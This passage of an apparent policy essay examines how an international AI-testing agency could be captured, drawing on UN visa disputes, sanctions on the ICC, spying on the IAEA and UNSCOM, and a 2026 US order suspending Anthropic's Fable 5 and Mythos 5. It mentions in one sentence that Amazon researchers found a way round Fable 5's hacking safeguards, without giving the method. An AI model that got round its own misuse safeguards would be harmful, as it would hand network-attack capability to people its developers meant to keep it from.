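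None of these figures measures loyalty. A Finn at the UN may have got the job because other states trusted Finns to be impartial, in which case the high count reflects Finland's restraint. The figures also don't show whether an official has fallen out with the government at home or serves another state. Amano, for example, was Japanese but was accused of favouring the United States.

Lang, Wellner and Kentikelenis (2024), in *Biased bureaucrats and the policies of international organizations*, came closer to measuring what officials do. They followed 835 IMF mission chiefs, who lead negotiations with borrowing countries, between 1980 and 2016. Because the same person dealt with several countries, they could estimate how far each chief departed from the conditions the fund would normally attach to a loan, and they found that these departures carried over from one country to the next. A mission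 chief one standard deviation stricter than average added about 2.2 conditions, or 6%. Those trained in economics departments that strongly favoured free markets were more likely to demand spending cuts and liberalisation.

When the borrower was a close US ally, the mission chief's own views no longer had a statistically significant effect. This fits Stone's account of informal governance. It also means an assessor can learn from where officials trained and worked, as well as from their nationality.

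### The few people who can test advanced models

An AI agency would recruit from a much narrower field than the IMF, which can choose among economists from nearly every country. Its evaluators would have to find dangerous abilities that a model's developer may have missed, and the best place to learn how is a company that builds such models. The Stanford AI Index for 2025 counted 40 notable models released in 2024 by institutions in the United States, 15 in China and three in Europe. The think tank MacroPolo found that, among the top 2% of researchers with papers at a leading AI conference in 2022, 57% worked in the United States and 12% in China.

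China's researchers depend less on American training than they used to. A 2025 Stanford study of the people behind the Chinese developer DeepSeek's models found that more than half had never studied or worked outside China. An agency that hired from both countries would therefore bring together two professional communities, each with ties to its own country's companies.

Government evaluators in the West already come largely from a few firms. At Britain's AI Security Institute, the chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and the chief technology officer, Jade Leung, at OpenAI. Paul Christiano, who became head of safety at the US institute in 2024, and Beth Barnes, who founded the independent evaluator METR, also worked at OpenAI. Their careers don't show that they favour their old employers, and some people leave a company because they disagree with it.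 But former employees may hold shares, and most will have learned the same ideas about which risks matter. The agency should at least make its evaluators sell shares in any company they might test.

Low public-sector pay makes the shortage worse. The British institute had more than 100 technical staff in 2025 and advertised salaries of up to £145,000, which is high for the civil service but far below what the leading companies offer. UN salaries follow those of the best-paid national civil service, in practice the American one. An AI agency that adopted the UN scale would struggle to hire experienced evaluators, and would find it hard to refuse a government that offered to lend some for free.

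Security clearances would give a government control over people it does not employ. Testing whether a model can help someone build nuclear or biological weapons may require secret information to judge whether its answers are correct. Only the government that owns the secrets can grant access to them, and it can withdraw that access without giving the agency a reason. The United States generally grants clearances only to its citizens, and its courts rarely question a refusal. The IAEA faced this problem when Libya gave up its weapons programme, and experts from the nuclear-weapon states examined the warhead designs. An American evaluator at an AI agency who hoped to return to classified work would have good reason to stay on friendly terms with the US government.

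Barring nationals of the leading states from testing those states' models would guard against capture, but it would greatly reduce the number of models the agency could test. Suppose the agency has 100 evaluators, of whom 45 are American, 20 are Chinese and 35 come from elsewhere, and a thorough test of one model takes ten people two months. If everyone can work on every model, the agency can test 60 models a year. If Americans and Chinese can't work on models made in either country, it can test only 21 of those models a year, and the other 65 evaluators have little to do, because few advanced models come from anywhere else. Mixed teams would keep the capacity and let each side watch the other, but they would give evaluators from both countries a close look at their rival's best models.

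## Choosing where the agency sits

The state that hosts an AI agency can refuse entry to a visiting minister or a newly hired evaluator, and a fair rule for sharing out posts is little use to someone who can't get into the country. The host has often been the strongest member. The UN is based in New York, the IMF and the World Bank in Washington, and China's World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai.

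### What a host controls

In a headquarters agreement, the host promises to limit its powers over a small part of its territory. It usually agrees to admit delegates and staff, keep its police out of the building, leave the organisation's files and messages alone, and exempt officials from lawsuits over their work. The host still controls everything around the building, including the airport, power supply and telephone network.

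Courts in the host country also help decide how far the organisation's immunity reaches. In 2015 Indian fishermen and farmers went to court in Washington to sue the International Finance Corporation, the World Bank's arm for lending to companies, over a coal-fired power station it had financed in Gujarat. The US Supreme Court ruled in 2019 that a 1945 American law gives international organisations only the same immunity as foreign governments, which has an exception for commercial activity. The villagers eventually lost on other grounds, and the UN has fuller immunity under a separate treaty. But an AI company that disliked its test results might sue the agency in the same way if the agency sat in the United States and its treaty left immunity vague.

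### The 1947 agreement

The United Nations signed its headquarters agreement with the United States in June 1947. Unless the agreement provides otherwise, American law applies in the UN's district in Manhattan and American courts have jurisdiction there. But the UN can make its own regulations for the district, and these override American law where the two conflict. American officials may not enter the district to perform official duties without the Secretary-General's consent. American authorities may not impede delegates, UN staff, accredited journalists or invited guests travelling to and from the district, whatever American relations with their governments. The United States must issue visas to these people free of charge and "as promptly as possible". Apart from these obligations, it keeps full control over who enters the country.

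The agreement has no deadline for visas, so officials can sit on an application until the meeting is over without ever refusing it.

The two sides have also disagreed about security from the start. When Congress approved the agreement, it added that nothing in the agreement weakened the country's right to protect its security. Washington has since claimed that it can refuse visas on grounds of "security, terrorism, and foreign policy", according to The Indian Express' *Can US deny visas to foreign officials attending UN General Assembly?* United Nations officials argued in a 1953 memorandum for the new Secretary-General, Dag Hammarskjöld, that the UN could not accept such a right, because the United States could then revoke any other UN right on the same grounds.

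When talks fail, the UN's headquarters agreement with the United States sends a dispute to three arbitrators, whose decision is final. The Secretary-General names one, the US Secretary of State names another, and these two choose the third. If they can't agree, the president of the International Court of Justice chooses. But if the Secretary of State declines to name an arbitrator, nobody else can, so the United States can stall a case against it. No such tribunal appears ever to have sat. An AI agency's agreement should let a neutral official appoint an arbitrator for any side that fails to do so within, say, 30 days.

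Complaints about the United States as host of the UN go to the Committee on Relations with the Host Country, which the General Assembly set up in 1971. The committee adopted its 2025 report by consensus (Michail, 2025, *Statement by the Chair*). The United States is a member, so it has a say in how the committee describes it.

### Visa refusals from 1988 to 2025

The arbitration clause had its main test in 1988. Congress had just banned offices of the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO) in the United States, and the Attorney General ordered the PLO's observer mission at the UN to close. The UN asked for arbitration, and the US government declined. In April the International Court of Justice advised unanimously, in *Applicability of the Obligation to Arbitrate under Section 21* (1988), that the United States had to arbitrate, but it still did not. In June a federal judge in New York ruled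 that Congress had not clearly intended to override the headquarters agreement, and the government chose not to appeal.

The mission stayed open, so the host gained nothing. But it was one of the host's own courts that kept it open, and Congress could probably have closed it with a more explicit law.

In November 1988 the United States refused a visa to Yasser Arafat, the PLO's chairman, who wanted to address the General Assembly. The Assembly voted by 154 to 2 to hold its debate on Palestine in Geneva, and Arafat spoke there on 13 December. The refusal delayed his speech by about two weeks and probably gave it a larger audience. The UN already had a hall big enough for the Assembly at its European headquarters, but an AI agency with a single building would have no second site of its own.

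In 2014 Iran chose Hamid Aboutalebi as its ambassador to the UN. He had links to the students who seized the American embassy in Tehran in 1979, though he said he had only translated for them. The Obama administration refused him a visa, the UN did not go to arbitration, and Iran eventually sent someone else. The United States had in effect vetoed another member's choice of representative, a power the UN Charter does not give it.

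Visa disputes with the host state can also disrupt meetings for other members. In April 2019, Russia blocked the agenda of the UN Disarmament Commission, in which all UN members discuss arms control, after Russia's chief delegate failed to get a US visa. The commission could not hold its formal session. In January 2020, Iran's foreign minister, Javad Zarif, missed a Security Council debate because he did not get a US visa, days after an American drone had killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani.

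In August 2025 the US State Department refused or revoked visas for officials of the PLO and the Palestinian Authority, including its president, Mahmoud Abbas, shortly before many Western governments recognised a Palestinian state at the UN General Assembly. The Assembly voted by 145 to 5 to let him speak by video. The United States kept him out of the in-person meetings and informal conversations where much of the diplomacy happens, but the recognitions went ahead.

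The American representative told the Assembly's legal committee in 2023 that the United States had issued 99% of the visas requested for that year's gathering of leaders, according to the United Nations. But that figure gives a president and a press officer equal weight, and a host that wanted to use visas as leverage would need to refuse only a few carefully chosen applicants.

### The refusals of 2026

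The clearest case of a host getting what it wanted came in May 2026, when Riyad Mansour, the Palestinian ambassador to the UN, was running for one of the General Assembly's 21 vice-presidencies. The State Department feared that he might preside over prominent sessions and told its diplomats in Jerusalem to press the Palestinians to withdraw him, according to a cable described in NPR's *The U.S. threatens to revoke the Palestinian U.N. ambassador's visa* (2026). The cable mentioned that Washington had exempted the Palestinian mission from visa sanctions the year before, and added, "It would be unfortunate to have to revisit any available options."

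Two days after the date on the cable, the UN confirmed that Mansour had withdrawn and that Lebanon's ambassador would take his place. A person familiar with the matter said that Mansour would not run for the next two years either (NPR, *Palestinians drop bid for a senior U.N. role after U.S. pressure*, 2026). The threat worked where earlier refusals had failed, probably because the Palestinians stood to lose their whole mission, and no vote to allow a video speech could have made up for that. The case also meets Carpenter and Moss's demand for proof of deliberate action better than most, since the intention is in writing and the result followed within two days. A host country could use the same method on any resident delegation, though one vice-presidency does not amount to capture.

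A few days later, Russian deputy foreign minister Alexander Alimov and Iranian foreign minister Abbas Araghchi missed a Security Council debate that China was chairing because the United States had denied them visas, according to PassBlue's *US Blocks Iranian and Russian VIPs From Participating in Security Council Debate* (2026). Farhan Haq, a UN spokesman, said he had the impression that reporters were asking him about refusals slightly more often than before. In September Alimov again failed to get a visa, and Washington did not explain why, according to ABP Live's *Russia Protests US Visa Refusal For Deputy Foreign Minister During UNGA*.

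The United States also refused Abbas a visa for a second year. Its stated reasons included the Palestinian Authority's legal action against Israel at two international courts (Associated Press' *Trump administration again denies visas for Palestinian delegation* (2026)). The host was therefore punishing a delegation at one international body partly for the Authority's actions at others. Iran's president received a visa even though the two countries had been at war since February, but Iranian state media reported that Washington had denied visas to some of his delegation, including his communications team (The Korea Times' *US refuses visas for Iran UN delegation members* (2026)).

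Delegates complained about US visa decisions in the Assembly's legal committee on 6 November. Sudan's representative said its head of state had been unable to come and deliver his speech, according to News Made Clear's *UN delegations raise concerns over US visa decisions* (2026), an AI-written summary of a UN press release. The American representative replied that her government took its obligations seriously.

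Keeping a delegate out can also change a vote. Suppose an AI agency's board has 35 members and a motion needs two-thirds of the votes cast. With 23 in favour and 12 against, it fails by one vote. If one opponent can't get a visa, 23 votes out of 34 are enough. Most governments keep a resident ambassador who could vote instead, so the danger is greatest for small states that fly somebody in. The General Assembly had to vote in both 2025 and 2026 before Abbas could appear by video. An AI agency's charter could avoid this by giving any delegate who has no visa two weeks before a meeting an automatic right to speak and vote over a secure link.

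### Listening in

Spies have also targeted international organisations, though nearly all the public evidence comes from leaks and unnamed officials. In March 2003 The Observer, a British newspaper, published a memo in which an official of the National Security Agency (NSA), America's signals intelligence service, asked British colleagues to help increase surveillance of Security Council delegations. He wanted to know how undecided members such as Chile, Angola and Pakistan would vote on the invasion of Iraq. Katharine Gun, a translator at the NSA's British counterpart, admitted to leaking the memo, and prosecutors dropped the case against her. The United States and Britain gave up on the resolution because they could not find the nine votes they needed, so any surveillance that took place did not win them the vote.

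The reported tapping of Mohamed ElBaradei's phone while he led the IAEA also achieved little. According to The Washington Post in December 2004, American officials had searched dozens of intercepted calls between him and Iranian diplomats for anything that would help remove him. They found no evidence of wrongdoing, and he kept his job.

In August 2013 the German magazine Der Spiegel reported that the NSA had broken the encryption of the UN's internal video conferences in 2012, and that the IAEA was on its list of targets. The report was based on documents leaked by the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden, which also described how the NSA had caught Chinese intelligence spying on the UN.

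China faces an accusation of its own in Addis Ababa, where it paid for and built the African Union's headquarters. In January 2018 the French newspaper Le Monde, citing unnamed African Union officials, reported that the building's servers had sent data to Shanghai every night between midnight and 2 a.m. from its opening in 2012 until technicians noticed in 2017, and that the African Union had since replaced the servers. China's ambassador to the African Union called the report absurd, and the organisation's leaders publicly dismissed it, although they had reason not to embarrass a major donor.

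An agency's location seems to matter less for spying than for visas. The African Union is based in Ethiopia, but China, which supplied the headquarters building, was the country suspected of spying on it. The IAEA is in neutral Austria, and the United States reportedly eavesdropped on it anyway. A host does have easier access to cables, landlords and local employees, so an agency in New York or Shanghai would be more exposed than one in Vienna.

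Spying would also do more damage at an AI agency than it did in these cases. A description of how a rival's data centre works, or a copy of the model running in it, could be valuable for years, whereas knowing how Chile will vote is useful for a few weeks. Companies that expected their secrets to leak would resist inspection, so the agency would know less about all its members.

### Reaching an agency in someone else's country

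The International Criminal Court (ICC), which tries individuals for war crimes and crimes against humanity, sits in The Hague. The United States is not a member, pays it nothing and has no vote. In February 2025 the Trump administration imposed sanctions on its chief prosecutor, Karim Khan, after the court's judges issued an arrest warrant for the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu. Anyone who gave Khan money, goods or technology risked fines and prison.

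*Trump's sanctions on ICC's chief prosecutor have halted tribunal's work* (Quell, 2025) described the first three months of the sanctions. Khan's bank accounts in Britain, his home country, were frozen. ICC staff said that Microsoft had cancelled his e-mail address and that he had moved to a Swiss provider. Microsoft later said that it had never suspended its services to the court, which does not fully address the claim about Khan's own account. Six senior officials left over concerns about sanctions, and the court's lawyers warned American employees that they could be arrested if they went home. Some non-governmental organisations stopped working with the court, and staff at one would not answer its e-mails. The investigation in Sudan, which has nothing to do with Israel, also stopped, according to a lawyer for the prosecutor in charge of it.

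Washington later added several judges to the list. Nicolas Guillou, a French judge, told Le Monde that he had lost accounts with companies such as Amazon and PayPal, and that a travel website had cancelled his hotel booking in France. European banks and firms comply with American sanctions because they depend on access to the dollar or the American market.

On 9 October 2026 the Trump administration sanctioned the entire International Criminal Court (ICC) for the first time. "Either the ICC will end its threats, or we will end the ICC," said Marco Rubio, the Secretary of State (The National, *US sanctions entire ICC for first time in Trump escalation*, 2026). The sanctions cut the court off from American banks, technology companies and dollars, and gave American firms six months to wind down their business with it (Los Angeles Times, *U.S. hits International Criminal Court with sweeping sanctions*,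 2026). Rubio said he had set the timing so that the court's members could propose a solution (JNS, *US Sanctions Entire International Criminal Court in The Hague*, 2026). He was using the court's dependence on American services to bargain with its 125 member governments.

The court had prepared for sanctions by moving its office computers from Microsoft software to open-source alternatives and making new arrangements for banking and health insurance, according to Reuters, cited in Financial Express' *US imposes fresh sanctions on ICC* (2026). The European Union could also invoke its blocking statute, which forbids European companies to comply with certain foreign sanctions. That law did little to protect European trade with Iran after 2018, when large firms left rather than risk American penalties. Three of the court's judges are suing the US government over the sanctions on them, according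 to MLex's *International Criminal Court sanctioned by US as judges fight blacklisting*.

It is too early to know whether the International Criminal Court will change course, but an earlier decision suggests how it might. The first Trump administration imposed sanctions in 2020 over the court's investigation into alleged crimes by American soldiers in Afghanistan. Joe Biden lifted them in April 2021. That September Karim Khan, the court's new prosecutor, announced that he would focus on the Taliban and Islamic State instead, citing limited resources and the gravity of their crimes. Those are respectable reasons, but he might have given the same ones if he had feared new sanctions.

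An AI agency would be easier to hurt this way than a court. Judges can write by hand if they must, but evaluators can't test an advanced model without advanced chips. Most of those chips come from American companies, and the US government licenses their sale abroad.

### Whose cloud holds the files

An agency's data may be subject to the laws of a country other than the one where the agency is based. Under the American CLOUD Act of 2018, a US company that receives a valid order must hand over data it controls, even when the servers are in another country. Chinese law obliges companies to support state intelligence work. In June 2025 Anton Carniaux, the legal director of Microsoft France, told a French senator under oath that he could not guarantee that the data of French public bodies would never go to American authorities without France's consent, though he added that this had not happened.

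UN treaties make the organisation's archives inviolable wherever they are and whoever holds them, and an AI agency's charter should include the same protection. But a cloud company may receive an order to hand over the agency's files without telling the agency, which would then have no way of learning that the protection had been violated.

Encryption solves part of the problem. If the agency alone holds the keys, a provider can hand over only scrambled files. But a computer normally has to unscramble data to work on it, and testing an advanced model means running it for days on many chips. Some newer chips keep data encrypted until it is inside the processor, but the agency then has to trust the manufacturer, which is usually American.

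Estonia keeps copies of its most important state databases in a data centre in Luxembourg, under a 2017 agreement that gives the servers much the same legal protection as an embassy. An AI agency could store its inspection reports, complaints and board papers on its own machines under a similar agreement, with a second copy in another country, and rent commercial computing power only for tests. If its cloud provider cut it off, the tests would stop but the agency would keep its evidence.

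### New York, Vienna or several places at once

Putting the agency in a great power's city would have advantages. Its evaluators would work near the leading laboratories, it could recruit from them, and the host would have more reason to remain a member. Some of the governments that chose the United States as the UN's home in 1946 hoped to keep the country involved, since it had never joined the League of Nations. But the choice of country would also determine who trusted an AI agency with information. Chinese companies would be unlikely to send details of their data centres to an office in Washington, and American companies would be just as reluctant to send theirs to Shanghai.

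A small neutral state has less to gain from refusing visas. In February 2023 Austria admitted Russian parliamentarians who were under EU sanctions to a meeting in Vienna of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, as its agreement with that body required. Ukraine and many others protested. Less than three months earlier, Poland had refused entry to Russia's foreign minister for a meeting of the same organisation. Austria still bought most of its gas from Russia at the time, so respect for the agreement may not have been its only motive. Austria also charges the UN and the IAEA a rent of seven euro cents a year for their Vienna offices.

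Austria's weakness as a host is security. For decades its criminal law punished foreign spies only if they worked against Austria itself, which is one reason so many of them live in Vienna. After a scandal in 2024, ministers promised to extend the law to cover spying on international organisations. An AI agency's founders should insist on that change before they agree to base it there.

Even if the agency sat in Vienna, its staff would need visas to visit data centres in California or Guizhou. The founding treaty should therefore oblige every member, not only the host, to issue inspectors long-term visas within a fixed time.

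The agency could also split its work, for example with its board and archive in Vienna, a testing laboratory in the United States and another in China. Each host would control only part of the agency, and the laboratories would be near the models they tested. But each laboratory would have little access to the other country's models, and if the two disagreed about a danger, the staff in Vienna might not have the means to check either finding. Duplicate equipment and security at every site would also add to the cost.

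For an agency that both the United States and China had joined, the best arrangement is probably a headquarters in a neutral country, with its own small testing laboratory and archive, plus offices near the main developers that keep no records. The strongest member could still spy on the agency or threaten it with sanctions, but could not decide who attended its meetings. The computing also needs to be divided carefully. If three sites each run a third of the tests on machines from different suppliers, one government's order might stop a third of the work, but if all three rent from the same American company, one order could stop all of it.

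## Finding out what the inspectors can see on their own

An inspectorate learns much of what it knows from its members. According to the IAEA, its inspectors carried out more than 3,150 verification activities at over 1,380 facilities and locations in 2024, and the agency drew conclusions about 175 states. Its inspectors count and seal nuclear material themselves, but member states developed much of their equipment, analyse many of their samples, pay some of their colleagues and tell them about undeclared sites. A member that supplies most of this help can influence what the agency knows even if it wins no votes.

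### What an inspectorate borrows

Nuclear inspections require trained people, cameras and detectors that run unattended for months, and images of places inspectors can't enter. They also require laboratories, especially when a state denies something. Inspectors wipe surfaces with cotton cloths, and a laboratory checks the cloths for microscopic uranium particles, whose mix of isotopes shows whether someone has enriched the material. The IAEA has its own laboratories near Vienna, and about two dozen others in roughly a dozen countries also analyze samples for it. The agency removes the inspected country's name from each sample and normally sends parts of the sample to more than one laboratory, so a single government would struggle to fake a result.

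The agency buys satellite images from private companies, many of them American. In March 2025 the US government suspended Ukraine's access to commercial images for several days, so an inspectorate would be safer with suppliers in more than one country.

More than twenty member states and the European Commission run programmes that support IAEA safeguards with money, equipment, training or staff. The United States started the first in 1977. According to *Evolution of a safeguards support program*, the agency then lacked the technology to inspect large nuclear industries and had no research programme to develop it. The United States planned to spend $5 million over five years. By about 1990 it was spending $6.9 million a year, equal to a tenth of the safeguards department's budget, according to *IAEA Safeguards and technical support programs*. In 2008 it pledged $51.8 million in voluntary contributions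 to the agency's work as a whole, on top of dues of about $103 million.

Brookhaven National Laboratory, a US government laboratory near New York, manages the programme from day to day. The Department of Energy chairs the committee that directs it, and the State Department, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Department of Defense have one vote each. Companies, national laboratories and consultants do the work, typically on about 80 tasks at a time. The programme also pays the salaries of "cost-free experts", who work at the agency for two years or more.

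The programme mainly answers formal requests from the IAEA, so Washington can choose which of the agency's problems to help solve but not what those problems are. If the Pentagon disliked a request, the public might never learn about it. An AI agency could publish every request for help, including those that members turned down. Equipment seems a weak means of capture anyway, because a better camera works just as well in a country friendly to the United States as in a hostile one. An expert who can read the files is a bigger risk.

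### How the agency checks a tip

The IAEA's Statute invites members to hand over any information they think would help. The agency made little use of such information until 1991, when inspectors discovered that Iraq had built a large secret weapons programme alongside the sites they had been visiting. Early in 1992 the Board confirmed that inspectors could ask to see undeclared sites. A year later the agency used American satellite photographs to support a request to visit two sites in North Korea, which refused and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

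Officials from a member state usually show intelligence to a few senior staff at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), sometimes without leaving a copy. The staff compare it with the accused state's declarations, earlier samples, trade records, scientific papers and satellite images. If the claim holds up, they ask the state to explain it and then to admit inspectors, who can take samples. Yukiya Amano, then the IAEA's director general, said in 2018 that the agency took no information at face value.

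Intelligence services protect their sources, so the agency may have to question a state about documents it isn't allowed to show that state. By checking a tip, the staff can also learn only whether it is true, not what the supplier left out or what it knows about its own allies.

### Iraq in the 1990s

The Security Council set up the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) in 1991 to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles, while the IAEA handled the nuclear side. UNSCOM borrowed nearly everything, including its inspectors and an American U-2 spy plane. From 1996, with the chairman's approval, its staff also intercepted Iraqi communications to find out how Iraq was hiding material.

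In January 1999 American officials, most of them unnamed, admitted to newspapers that US intelligence officers had worked undercover on UNSCOM's inspection teams in Iraq. In March The Washington Post reported that for about three years American agencies had also hidden listening equipment in the system that relayed UNSCOM's video, without telling the commission's leaders. Rolf Ekéus, who had chaired the commission until 1997, said in 2002 that the United States had pressed inspectors for information outside their mandate, such as Saddam Hussein's whereabouts.

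American officials have said that the United States used UNSCOM to gather intelligence. It is harder to say how much this served purposes other than disarmament, because the security services that hid Iraq's weapons records also guarded Saddam, and the same intercept could help with an inspection or an air strike. American and British aircraft attacked those services in December 1998, but no public evidence shows which targets came from the inspections.

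UNSCOM's inspectors uncovered a biological weapons programme that Iraq had denied having, and the spying doesn't prove that their findings were false. But the spying did confirm Iraq's accusations, and for the next four years the only inspections in Iraq were routine IAEA checks on declared material.

### The Niger documents

In December 2002 the IAEA asked the United States for the evidence behind its claim that Iraq had tried to buy uranium in Niger. American officials had held the documents since October. They handed over copies on 4 February 2003, a week after President George W. Bush made a similar claim in his State of the Union address. They warned the agency at the time that they could not confirm the reports.

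Jacques Baute, who led the agency's nuclear inspections in Iraq, found the flaws within hours, partly by using an internet search engine. One letter, dated October 2000, had the signature of a foreign minister who had left office in 1989. Another cited the wrong constitution. Baute asked the American and British governments for an explanation, and outside experts agreed with him that the papers were forgeries. Mohamed ElBaradei reported this to the Security Council on 7 March, thirteen days before the invasion.

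The agency acted independently here, against the wishes of its largest contributor, on the most important question of the day. It helped that the forgeries were crude enough to check against public records, and that its inspectors had by then made 218 visits to 141 sites in Iraq, so the agency knew a good deal without American help. Better forgeries might have kept Baute busy for months. The case also shows that an honest finding can do little if a government has already made up its mind.

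### Syria's reactor

On 6 September 2007 Israeli aircraft destroyed a building near Deir ez-Zor in eastern Syria. Israel had shown the United States photographs from inside it that spring, and both governments believed that it was a nuclear reactor built with North Korean help. Neither told the IAEA until April 2008, when American officials briefed the agency. ElBaradei criticised the United States for the delay and Israel for bombing before inspectors could look.

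Syria had by then cleared the site and put up a new building. It let inspectors visit once, in June 2008, and their samples contained uranium particles that had gone through chemical processing. In May 2011 the agency concluded that the original building was "very likely" a reactor that Syria should have declared. The Board reported Syria to the Security Council, which took no action. After the fall of Bashar al-Assad the new government cooperated, and in 2025 the agency reported processed uranium at another site that it suspected was linked to the reactor.

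Two governments decided when the agency could start work, and they waited until there was little left to inspect. Nobody gave the agency false evidence, and its eventual finding rested partly on its own samples. If the governments had told the agency in the spring, Syria might have refused entry or hidden the fuel, which is presumably why they waited. This kind of influence leaves no trace in an agency's files, because the agency has nothing to file until it is briefed.

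### Iran from 2005 to 2026

In July 2005 American officials brought documents to Vienna that they said were from a laptop belonging to an Iranian weapons programme. The files covered explosives tests and the design of a missile warhead. Iran called them forgeries. The suppliers did not let the agency give Iran copies of much of the material, and ElBaradei complained about this in 2008. Under Amano the agency published a long summary in November 2011. By then more than ten states had contributed information, and the agency judged it credible overall because it agreed with what inspectors had collected themselves.

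In December 2015 Amano reported that Iran had run a coordinated effort towards a nuclear weapon until the end of 2003, and that the agency had found no credible sign of weapons-related work after 2009. The Board closed the inquiry as part of that year's nuclear deal. The public still can't check where the laptop files came from, so readers' confidence in the finding depends on how far they trust the agency's cross-checking.

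The evidence is better for a later part of the Iran file. In 2018 Israeli agents stole an archive of nuclear documents from Tehran, and Israel's prime minister named a warehouse in the Turquzabad district. IAEA inspectors went there in February 2019, after somebody had emptied it, and found particles of processed uranium that Iran never credibly explained. The inspectors collected this evidence themselves, although Israel, Iran's main enemy, had identified the site.

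The Board's Western members then set the timetable by passing a resolution in November 2024 that asked Rafael Grossi, Amano's successor, for a comprehensive report by the spring. His report of 31 May 2025 found that Iran had used undeclared material in a secret programme until the early 2000s, but found no credible sign that such a programme was still running. On 12 June the Board found Iran in non-compliance, and Israel attacked the next day. The United States bombed Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan on 22 June.

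Iranian officials accused Grossi of paving the way for the attacks. Their intelligence ministry published papers that it said proved he had worked with Israel, but nobody independent has authenticated them. Benjamin Netanyahu has said that in November 2024 he ordered preparations for the operation, so he was not waiting for the vote. During the bombing, Grossi said publicly that his inspectors had no proof of a systematic effort to build a weapon, which undercut the case for war. Israel and its allies used the agency's finding, but the public evidence doesn't show that they dictated it.

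Because of the attacks, the agency lost most of its own ability to monitor Iran. Iran had declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025, and inspectors were due there the next day. They never got in, and the agency still doesn't know exactly where the plant is, according to Libnanews' *Iran* (2026). The agency also can't say what has happened to the 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60% that Iran had when the attacks began, which would be enough for up to ten weapons if enriched further.

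In September 2026 inspectors visited the power station at Bushehr, and the Board reported Iran to the Security Council for the first time in twenty years (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*). Iran says inspections cannot resume until the American military threat ends (JNS, *IAEA chief says Iran hasn’t disclosed information on nuclear material*, 2026). On 15 November Kazem Gharibabadi, a deputy foreign minister, said the agency probably wanted access to judge how well American weapons had worked (La Nouvelle Tribune, *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA*, 2026).

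He gave no evidence for this, and the agency has its own obvious reason to look for enough uranium for ten bombs. But a report on the condition of the underground halls would interest American planners, and the United States sits on the Board that receives the agency's reports. Iran can also point to UNSCOM as a precedent. Until inspectors return, the agency has to rely on satellite images and on tips, many of which will come from the countries that bombed the sites.

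### Who owns what an AI inspector would need to see

An AI agency would probably start with fewer independent sources of information than the IAEA has. It could buy satellite pictures of data centres, which show buildings, cooling equipment and power lines, and collect records of electricity use and chip sales. None of this would show what a company was training inside, or what the finished model could do.

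American companies, led by Nvidia, design most of the world's advanced AI chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of them, using machines from the Dutch company ASML. Huawei leads China's effort to develop domestic alternatives. Konstantin Pilz and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the United States had about 75% of the computing performance in a worldwide list of AI supercomputers and China had 15%. These shares are approximate because the list covered perhaps 10% to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer performance.

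Measuring AI computing capacity by location also exaggerates how much of it most countries control. Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* (2026) reports that the United Kingdom hosts about 4% of the world's AI computing capacity but has sovereign control over only about 0.1%.

The leading models are even more concentrated. In 2026 the strongest came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, all American, and these companies keep their best models on servers they control. Chinese developers publish many of theirs as open-weight models, which anyone can test without permission and keep a copy of that nobody can take back. In this respect, independent evaluators can examine Chinese AI more easily than American AI. A Chinese developer could still keep its best model private, or its government could order it to.

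Britain's AI Security Institute has £360 million of government money, while its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), was due to receive about $10 million in 2026, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The British institute can probably test models better than any other public body, but even with this money it depends on American companies and the American government to let it do so.

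### The American order of June 2026

Anthropic released two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on 9 June 2026. They were the same underlying system, but Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against misuse in hacking, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected organisations that defend computer networks. A week later, a minister told the House of Lords that the British institute had tested both before release (Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)).

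At 5:21 pm Washington time on 12 June, Anthropic received a government order to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign staff, from using either model (Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026)). The government did not publish the order, but reporters obtained it. In it, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located" (NewsTimes' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026)). Anthropic could not check its users' nationality at such short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

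Lutnick feared that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia could use the models, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). A report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way round some of Fable's safeguards, prompted the order. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) claims that weaker models, including the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7, found the same software flaws. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, but outsiders could repeat the comparison.

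The legal basis was new. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the department had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export. The department now treated a query to a model as an export. The firm found no precedent for applying rules written for countries such as China and Russia to every foreigner.

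On 18 June, four members of Congress from both parties asked which tests supported the decision and whether the department judged other companies' models by the same standard (*Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the "Claude Mythos 5"*, Office of Representative Liccardo, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not formally reviewed the order and that the law didn't require them to (S&P Global, 2026).

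Lutnick relaxed the order in stages. On 26 June he allowed Mythos to go to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and reserved the right to change the list "at any time" (Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026)). All the organisations were American, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). After weeks of negotiation, the European Union had been offered Mythos early in June and had lost it within days.

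He withdrew the controls on 30 June, after 18 days. In return, Anthropic agreed to report security risks and work with the government on how to release future models, and the department kept the right to bring back the licences (Cybersecurity News (2026)). Anthropic also promised American government testers earlier access to new models, staff to work alongside them and computing power for their tests.

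### What an international evaluator would have lost

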